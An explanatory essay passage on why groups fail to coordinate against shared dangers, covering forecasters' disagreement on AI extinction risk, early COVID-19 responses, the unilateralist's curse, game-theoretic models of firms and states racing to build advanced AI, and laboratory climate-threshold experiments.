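Participants spent months exchanging arguments, and the organisers paid them for persuading each other, but the two groups' views barely moved closer. The institute then brought together 22 people with especially different views on AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but expected that even one of the best they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Much of the dispute was about timing, since their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years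 were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. That result slightly favours the experts, but the people who did best on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

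In another study from 2025, the institute asked biologists and security specialists how likely people are to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most didn't expect to see this warning sign before 2030, but tests showed that an OpenAI model had already matched such a team.

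The disagreement matters more for some government decisions than for others. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for AI comes to about 0.05 per cent a decade. At that level, the $20 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for nuclear and AI risks would pay for itself if it removed about a sixteenth of the AI risk and none of the nuclear risk. A government can therefore fund safety research without deciding which group is right, but it can't avoid that question when considering whether to halt a technology worth trillions.

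### Early 2020

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) repeated a Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of the COVID-19 virus spreading between people. On 30 January it declared an international emergency, the strongest formal alarm it had, but many governments did little for weeks. Six weeks later, on 11 March, it called the outbreak a "pandemic", a word with no legal force under its rules, and much of the world shut down within days. The word may not have made much difference, because Italy had locked down two days earlier and cases were rising everywhere.

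Some outsiders saw the danger early. On 26 January Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb, who study complex systems and extreme risks, published a short note urging governments to restrict travel at once. In late February, by contrast, the US Surgeon General was telling the public to stop buying masks, advice that American health officials reversed in April. Other outsiders were badly wrong. In mid-March the law professor Richard Epstein predicted about 500 American deaths, and Elon Musk expected almost no new American cases by the end of April. People now remember the outsiders who were right, which makes outsiders as a group look better than they were.

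Professional forecasters also did poorly. On 20 February a panel of superforecasters gave a 3 per cent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later, and it did. American share prices reached a record on 19 February and then fell by a third. The fall doesn't prove that traders had been irrational, but anyone who deferred to them wouldn't have prepared.

Scott Alexander cites the superforecasters' result in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020), but argues that better forecasts weren't the main thing missing. In his view, someone who in February saw only a 10 per cent chance of disaster should still have stocked up on masks, because they cost little compared with the harm. The physicist Isidor Rabi made a similar point to Fermi in 1939. When Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and explained that he meant 10 per cent, Rabi answered that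 10 per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

Taiwan and South Korea reacted much faster than most countries. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and South Korea approved a test in early February. Both had lived through a frightening outbreak of a related virus, SARS in Taiwan in 2003 and MERS in South Korea in 2015, and had rewritten their plans afterwards. This is good evidence against the law of continued failure. It also shows that they needed a smaller version of the same disaster to learn from, recent enough for officials to remember.

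### When one mistaken actor is enough

Trusting your own judgement is riskier when you can act on it alone and nobody can undo the result. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want to do good and can each act alone, for example by publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Suppose publication would be harmful, and ten scientists each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes. With a hundred scientists, the chance of publication is over 99 per cent.

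The scientist who acts is usually the one who has overestimated the benefits most, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has overestimated what the item is worth. Even if every scientist is careful and well-meaning, the group will act too often. If they all read the same flawed study, their errors will coincide and the chance of publication will fall back towards 5 per cent, so the problem is worse when they think independently.

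Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others would decide, by talking to them, voting, or imagining their judgement if they can't consult them. Even requiring just two of the ten to agree cuts the chance of a mistaken publication from 40 per cent to about 9, and requiring a majority cuts it to roughly one in 360,000. But if all ten must agree, a publication that would save lives has a 40 per cent chance of being blocked by someone's mistake, assuming the same 5 per cent error rate.

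This is a stronger case for modesty than any argument about trees. It applies to acts that are hard to reverse, and much less to studying a danger or warning people about it, since others can check a warning before they act on it. False alarms still do harm, because officials who hear them learn to ignore real warnings, much as buyers of used cars learn not to believe sellers.

### Who decides which risks count

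Any rule that tells people to defer to a group needs somebody to choose the group. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the present choice. They argue that a small, unrepresentative circle has defined existential risk to fit its own beliefs: that humanity should develop technology as far as it can, that creating more happy lives is a great good, and that the far future matters most. On Bostrom's definition, a permanent failure to reach humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Someone who doesn't want to settle the galaxy might call the same future a success. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from what the future should be like, and to involve a much wider range of people in deciding which risks are acceptable.

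The 2022 tournament gives their complaint some support. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The movement has funded much of the research on these risks. The experts' estimates could be higher because they know more, because of the people they spend time with, or because people who already fear extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it.

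Still, the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. Shulman and Thornley justified their programme with ordinary safety rules and the lives of present-day Americans, without any of the assumptions that Cremer and Kemp reject, and the 2026 polls found that people far outside one movement worry about human survival. Cremer and Kemp's objection has more force against proposed remedies. Most people would like to avoid extinction, but they may disagree about how much surveillance to accept or economic growth to give up for a small reduction in the risk, and skill at forecasting doesn't entitle anyone to make that choice for them.

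### When everyone believes it privately

Suppose two governments are playing the assurance game described at the start, in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Both have privately concluded that a technology is dangerous, and each would hold back if the other did. But each sees only a 40 per cent chance that the other is convinced. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average and carrying on is worth 2, so both carry on. Even if a spy tells one government that its rival is worried, that may not change anything, because the government knows that the rival still doubts that it is convinced and will therefore carry on. Both governments need to learn openly, in full view of each other, that the other is convinced.

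People often make this harder by hiding what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in *Now Out of Never* (1991) he used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his example, ten people privately dislike a regime. One will protest alone, but each of the others will join only after a certain number of people have. The next most willing person is waiting for two protesters, so the protest stops at one. If that person becomes a little braver and needs to see only one other protester, they join in. That brings in the third, who was waiting for two, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Nobody could have predicted this from people's public behaviour, and hardly anyone's private opinion had to change. In a survey about four months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 per cent of East Germans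 said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Modesty can also hide opinions. Suppose Beatrice hears that Adam is 80 per cent sure and moves from 40 to 60 per cent, and Charlie, who also started at 40, does the same without telling anyone where he began. A newcomer who averages the three gets about 67 per cent, although their original opinions averaged about 53. This is why Lewis wants people to report their own reading of the evidence as well as their final view. The more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed an open letter on pacing AI in July 2026 gave their colleagues this sort of information, because anyone at those companies who had kept quiet about similar worries could now see how many people had signed.

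A less dramatic example is the Bank of Japan, which failed for nine years to persuade people that prices would rise by 2 per cent. *Bank of Japan's Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023) uses game theory to explain why. After a long period of stable prices, everyone expected prices to stay the same and knew that everyone else did too. A shopkeeper might believe the bank but would still hesitate to raise prices if rivals and customers seemed not to believe it. The paper contrasts this with Brazil's Real Plan of 1994, in which the government had businesses quote prices in a new, stable unit for several months before making that unit the currency. Shoppers could see everyone else using it. Monthly inflation fell from over 40 per cent in June to under 2 per cent in August.

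A central bank with nine years, full control of its currency and a public target couldn't shift a shared belief about prices. Governments trying to establish a shared belief about an unprecedented danger have less to work with. Opinion polls help inside a country by showing worried citizens that others share their worry, but a government can learn little from them about what a foreign rival believes or will do. Even complete openness is enough for cooperation only in the assurance game, not in a prisoner's dilemma.

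## Models of rivals racing toward a shared danger

If openness is enough only in an assurance game, it matters which game the builders of advanced AI are playing. Since 2013, economists and philosophers have tried to work this out by modeling what a rival gains from speed and what everyone loses in a disaster, then calculating what self-interested rivals would do. They disagree, mostly because they assume different things about how one rival responds when the other slows down.

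The first formal model, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), leaves such responses out. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level, which we can take to be a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 that it cannot later change. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, each thinks that losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. Each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and they mind losing only half as much, both choose a safety level of 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

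In this model, the chance of disaster rises to two thirds if the two hostile teams can see each other's skill, because a leading team with a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that can observe and respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to a maximum speed of 1. Safety, which includes both technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than the maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

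A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

This example uses round numbers, which are not estimates for AI. Investors discount future profits at 10 per cent a year (*r* = 0.10), joint progress at full speed raises profits by 6 per cent a year (α − β = 0.06), and safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5). Above the threshold, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year.

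If the firms start level at the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow by 3 per cent a year without any risk. Each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03) = 1/0.07, or about $14.30. If they race forever, profits grow by 6 per cent a year, but the risk, λ, works like extra discounting, so the same dollar is worth 1/(0.04 + λ). That is about $16.70 if λ is 2 per cent and $11.10 if it is 5 per cent. The two paths are equally valuable when λ is 3 per cent.

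At 2 per cent, therefore, the firms would choose to race even if they could sign a binding contract to pace. Racing at that level of risk has an even chance of ending in disaster within 35 years and is certain to do so eventually, but investors who discount at 10 per cent care little about profits that far away. The firms agree with each other in this case, but the people who would suffer from the disaster have no say. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of the wider harm.

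### Three regions of risk

So far we have compared only the value of two paths. Whether firms would stay on either path depends on α itself as well as on the difference between α and β. Suppose α is 0.16 and β is 0.10. Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety threshold. With a constant risk, their two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 3 per cent here, and (1 − *g*)α, which is 8 per cent.

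| Yearly risk above the threshold | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Racing only |
| 3% to 8% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 8% | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same 3 per cent at which the two paths were equally valuable, because any firm can secure the value of racing without the other's agreement. A firm that races alone sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same risk as if both raced, and its profits are at least as high because its rival is no further ahead. If racing is worth more than pacing, a firm will therefore leave any arrangement to pace.

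The upper cutoff depends on what a firm with a lead would do. A firm that is level with a rival who never slows gains nothing by slowing down, because the rival pushes the frontier forward anyway. But a firm that is ahead can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. Two years of pacing would set it back by one year's progress, which lowers its later profits by about 15 per cent, but would spare it two years of risk. At a risk of 8 per cent a year, the loss and the benefit are equal. Above that, a leader would do better to slow down, so always racing is no longer a sensible strategy. This result requires strategies to make sense from every position, including unequal ones. Even above 8 per cent, two firms that stayed exactly level, each certain that the other would never slow down, would have no reason to stop racing.

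The middle region contains an inadequate equilibrium in the exact sense. At a risk of 5 per cent, a firm that earns $10 billion a year is worth about $143 billion if both firms pace and $111 billion if both race. Racing is a Nash equilibrium because a firm that slows down alone loses its position and gains little safety. It is also Pareto-dominated because both firms would gain from pacing. Pacing is feasible without a court or treaty because neither firm wants to abandon it while the other keeps to it. Demsetz's objection to comparing real institutions with an ideal doesn't apply, since the better outcome is as stable as the worse one.

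The incentive that keeps the firms in the worse outcome can be tiny. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead would end up only 1.5 per cent worse off if it paced until its rival caught up and then went back to racing than if it raced all along, but that loss is enough to deter it from pacing.

The middle region is (1 − *g*)β wide, which is 5 percentage points in the example. It widens as a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits, and it disappears if firms don't hurt each other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 0.8 of the maximum speed, they would fall to 1.2 and 3.2 per cent, and at a risk of 5 per cent only pacing would be stable. This is a good argument for funding safety research even if you expect firms to be selfish, because the research makes restraint more profitable as well as making the technology safer. But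 if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive however close safety research comes to the maximum speed.

Firms also have to slow down early enough, because in this model existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. In the example, every year of racing beyond the threshold takes a year's pause to undo. At a risk of 5 per cent, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that a pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 3.6 years, so two firms that had already raced for four years past the threshold would both rather keep racing.

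Firms can also use strategies that depend on the past, such as the trigger strategy described at the start. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a strategy sustains pacing whenever the risk stays at or below the upper cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The threat to race is believable because racing is itself a stable outcome.

### What hidden progress does

A firm's threat to resume racing works only if the firm can detect its rival's cheating. AI companies often use models internally before the public sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the new system. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead, and keeps it after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

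With the same numbers, pacing can't survive any delay if the risk is below 3 per cent. It survives a delay of up to about a year and a half at 3.5 per cent, up to about 6.5 years at 5 per cent, and of any length at 8 per cent or above. These periods are this long only because the example describes a slow industry. If every rate in it were ten times higher, the year and a half would shrink to less than two months.

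Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator embedded in the company. But they assume that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. A powerful system could do harm, or speed up the firm's research, even if the firm never deploys it.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers two firms that cannot restart once they stop. In this model the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. Suppose there is some point at which a firm would stop if its rival already had. Then the firms never race forever if each sees immediately when the other stops and both know that they are both rational. If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, it keeps developing the technology in the meantime, so the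 rival falls behind and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

Then they add distrust by having each firm suspect that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. In their example, racing leads to disaster after a year on average. If each firm sees only about one chance in twelve that its rival is rational, the outcome depends on how long it takes, on average, to learn that a rival has stopped. If it takes more than about 2.3 years, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date, though they may also race. Between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. Below seven months, stopping becomes likely again.

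When a firm is slow to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof means a long time in danger, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm prefers to see the other stop first, and neither stops. When news is very fast, a firm can safely stop first, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow. A partial monitoring system could therefore be worse than almost none.

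These results don't contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't respond to each other's restraint, so they can use the knowledge only to judge how fast they must go to compete. In the later models, firms can see whether a rival is holding back and reward that restraint by holding back too.

### Two states and four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all economically useful work) until scientists broadly agree it is safe. In the paper's model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a state that races gets there first and zero if a state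 that pauses does.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. These values and the gap between the states determine which of four "worlds" they are in.

| World | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
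| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). In the main case, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, which is an assurance game, and above 8.9 both pause whatever they expect of each other. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the benefit, these boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the original boundaries to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners can't be as confident of winning.

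Suppose one state has a clear lead and would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other values as in the main case. Both race if *C* is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values the result is Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, but the laggard's only real chance is to cut corners. Reassurance wouldn't help here, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the frontrunner had paused.

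The boundaries are surprisingly low if a catastrophe could mean extinction, which most people would consider far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But the model makes pausing look too attractive. Even if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, at no risk, so the pause is really a careful race. A real moratorium would delay the prize for both sides, perhaps for decades, and might still leave some danger at the end. The model also uses a single number for both the risk a racing state takes and the speed it gains.

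In a simpler game, nobody builds anything during a pause, which avoids the first of these problems. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assigns a value of zero to both sides pausing. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and the chance of doom is 10 per cent. If your rival has paused, building alone is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as pausing. If the chance of doom is higher, you would rather pause too, and the game is an assurance game; if it is lower, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The crossover drops to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50 per cent if doom is only as bad as winning is good. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't change the crossover, because you can't lose to a rival who isn't building, but it does affect how sure you need to be that the rival has paused.

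### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar Tan (2026), comes close to the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anybody. Suppose general AI is worth 10 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 1, it is safe with a probability of 80 per cent, and a catastrophe would do 100 in damage to each state. The leader can expect 8 − 20 − 1 = −13. The follower gets no prize but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it can expect −20. Leading is better by 7, so both states hurry to deploy general AI even though they expect it to hurt them.

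If the damage from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the leader expects −33 and the follower −40, so leading is still better by 7. Both suffer the same damage whoever causes the catastrophe, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss. In this example, the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25 when the damage is 100, and its upper end rises to 51.25 when the damage is 200.

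The pressure to race is stronger if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70. In its view, leading then also lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, so the more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to rush.

Tan argues that nuclear weapons are different because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The harm a nuclear war would cause therefore counts against attacking, and the greater that harm, the more cautious the state becomes.

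The arithmetic is right, but it only compares leading with following a rival who deploys anyway. It leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. If we count that as zero for both, and assume that each has an even chance of being first if both rush, the original numbers give this table:

| | Other waits | Other deploys |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0, 0 | −20, −13 |
| You deploy | −13, −20 | −16.5, −16.5 |

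This is an assurance game, because each state does better by matching its rival's choice, whether that is to deploy or to wait. The cost of a catastrophe also no longer cancels out. If it were only 20, deploying alone would be worth 3 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. At 100, a state should wait if it sees more than a 21 per cent chance that its rival will wait too, and at 200 it needs only about 10 per cent. A worse catastrophe therefore makes waiting easier, provided there is some chance that the rival will also wait.

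Tan defends the narrower comparison by saying that it describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default". If so, Tan's paper explains why states that expect each other to race will keep racing, and Fudenberg and Koh would agree with that for the middle region. But the paper doesn't show that these states have no better equilibrium. This matters in practice because a state that believes Tan's version has no reason to look for one.

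Two changes would remove the suicide region in Tan's model. The first is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 49 per cent of it for states to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them combined. The second is to make any state that deploys an unsafe system forfeit a deposit of 200, twice each state's loss from a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could pay such a deposit if the catastrophe were global. Monitoring would make the race less intense while both sides were far from finishing, but the trailing state might launch an unsafe system in desperation if it saw that its rival was about to finish.

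### More than two players, and dangers nobody can measure

Most of these models have two players, and adding more usually makes things worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and disaster becomes more likely. Like Tan, Bueno de Mesquita et al. find that firms may race toward something with a negative expected value, in their case when the market is large enough.

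Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that each member of a larger group bears a smaller share of a fixed total harm, as with an overgrazed pasture. This reasoning fits extinction less well, because each victim suffers it in full. But each member of a larger group does have less influence on whether the disaster happens, because one other racer is enough to push the frontier past the threshold. *Racing to Ruin* offers a more hopeful result. If every firm can immediately see the others stop, the argument that they will all stop in time also works for more than two firms.

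The two rivals may also not both be racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start. If they are right, the United States would be choosing its best response, in the models' terms, to a strategy that China hasn't adopted.

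The assumption I would trust least — in any of these models — is that the players know the risk.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see both the safety threshold and each other's position relative to it. In reality nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is much harder to count than planes or missiles. This uncertainty matters most for trigger strategies, under which any apparent breach ends the agreement. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one firm mistook the other's compliance for racing, the agreement would have less than an even chance of lasting 14 years.

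Rivals also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the true danger. Suppose the true risk in the worked example is 5 per cent a year, and one firm knows this but the second believes it is 2 per cent. The second firm thinks racing is worth $16.70 per dollar of profit and pacing $14.30, so it races. The better-informed firm's best response is to race too, and each dollar of profit turns out to be worth $11.10 to both. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic player decides for everyone. Disagreements this large are realistic, since experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

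Roussel and colleagues think governments' perception of the danger is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that governments now fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing the race. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a claim that amounts to setting the winner's advantage close to its maximum.

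Statements by the companies are hard to interpret too. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Players in an assurance game would say this, but so would players in a prisoner's dilemma, who also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. To tell the two games apart, you would have to know whether either company would keep going after all the others had stopped.

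Finally, states and companies are run by people whose interests can differ from those of the institution. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatience makes pacing harder to sustain if the risk grows as the frontier advances, because the worst danger comes later. An official who expects to leave office in three years may therefore race when the country as a whole would pace. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds a more personal motive. Someone who expects to die of old age, and believes that superintelligence could prevent it, may value winning almost as much as they fear doom. Their crossover would be close to 50 per cent, even if it were 1 per cent for the country they lead.

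## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a shared loss

Models like these can show that a group has a better equilibrium, but not how often real people reach it. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with a game. Six students each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their savings with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, which they knew from the start. Nobody got a contribution back. When a group succeeded, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

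If the players split the target equally, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Ten groups played at each risk level. Five reached the target at 90 per cent, one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

The failures at 10 per cent were sensible, because safety cost more than it was worth. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) work out the game's equilibria in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Reaching exactly €120 is a Nash equilibrium at 90 per cent, provided nobody has to pay more than €36. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, since no player can raise €120 alone. This makes it an assurance game, and half the groups failed even though everyone knew the danger and the price of avoiding it. Players were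 also tempted throughout to pay less than the rest of their group, because anyone who did so could expect to take home more than the others, whether the group succeeded or failed.

### How bad the loss is, and where it begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to raise, but some of the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) did not. The experiment had 400 students in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions, and each group played one round that counted. Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips, ten priced at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, every member lost money. Before buying, players proposed a group target and made a nonbinding pledge.

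When groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15, eight of the ten avoided the loss. When only the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten avoided it. When only the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips, no group eliminated the risk of the loss, and only one reduced it, to 93 per cent. These groups bought about 77 chips on average, although their members had pledged 158. When both were uncertain, three groups reduced the risk, at best to 80 per cent.

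This is because an unknown threshold changes which game the players are playing. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each. Your own 15 cost €6 and pay you back 75 cents, so you would buy them, spending a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to you, and the chip pays you another 5 cents, so you get back 20 cents for your €1. The ten of you together get back €2. If everyone buys every chip, each player ends up with €30, compared with €16 if nobody buys any. But a player who skips the ten expensive chips while the others buy theirs can expect €38, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

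Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect, because players can compare the cost of safety with the average loss. But the test was mild. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was nearly twice what it cost a player to avert it, whereas governments often disagree about whether there will be any loss at all.

The same arithmetic predicts a sharp boundary at a range of 15.8 chips, which is the loss divided by a chip's net cost (15/0.95). Buying a €1 chip is in your own interest only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than that. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, again with ten groups of ten students per range.

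| Threshold | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that made themselves safe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | The whole €15, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games. In the rows between them, widening the range from 10 chips to 20 stopped every group from reaching safety. The model's predicted boundary lies between those two values.

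### A replication with a warning halfway

These students had only one round that counted, whereas governments can watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore returned to Milinski's ten rounds in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university, gave each $40 and divided them into groups of six, with ten groups in each of four conditions. A group that fell short of the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. When the threshold was known to be $120, nine of the ten groups succeeded. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the average chance of success was 42 per cent.

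That is far better than Barrett and Dannenberg's near-certain failure, partly because the range started at zero, so even the first dollar bought some safety. Free riding was also less severe than the 42 per cent suggests. These groups contributed $101 on average, close to the roughly $107 that would have maximised their joint earnings. The optimum was no higher because guaranteed safety would have cost them everything they had. Uncertainty did part of its harm here by making safety more expensive.

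In the other two conditions, players learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 didn't help. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the average chance of success to 61 per cent, though with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance. With the narrower range, $22 from each player would have made a group completely safe, but most groups aimed for about $20 each, and only two of the ten reached $132. Free riding can explain the shortfall. If everyone is giving $22, a player who gives $1 less keeps that dollar for certain and adds only about 70 cents to their expected loss.

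Groups continue to coordinate well when they know the threshold. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, groups with a target of 120 tokens contributed about 122 on average, and adding an unrelated risk to the players' own money made almost no difference.

### Pledges between rich and poor

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, adapted Milinski's game so that players started with a record of past contributions. In the experiment, 240 German students played in groups of six, each with €40 and a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. A computer made the contributions for the first three of the ten rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from every player. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, so the poor players had €28 left when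 they began choosing their own contributions and the rich players still had €40. Some groups could also announce, twice during the game, how much they planned to give.

| Groups that reached €120 | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Only one of Milinski's ten groups had succeeded at the same risk. The head start probably helped, because once each player had paid €6, giving up left them with only €17 on average, while finishing left them with €20.

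With only ten groups per condition, even the rise from two successes to six could be chance. Behaviour within the groups is clearer. In the unequal groups that failed, rich players gave €12.83 each over the whole game and poor players gave €18.17. In those that succeeded, rich and poor players each gave about €20. Rich players in successful groups also gave more in the first free round, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more during the free rounds, but only 62 per cent of the rich did.

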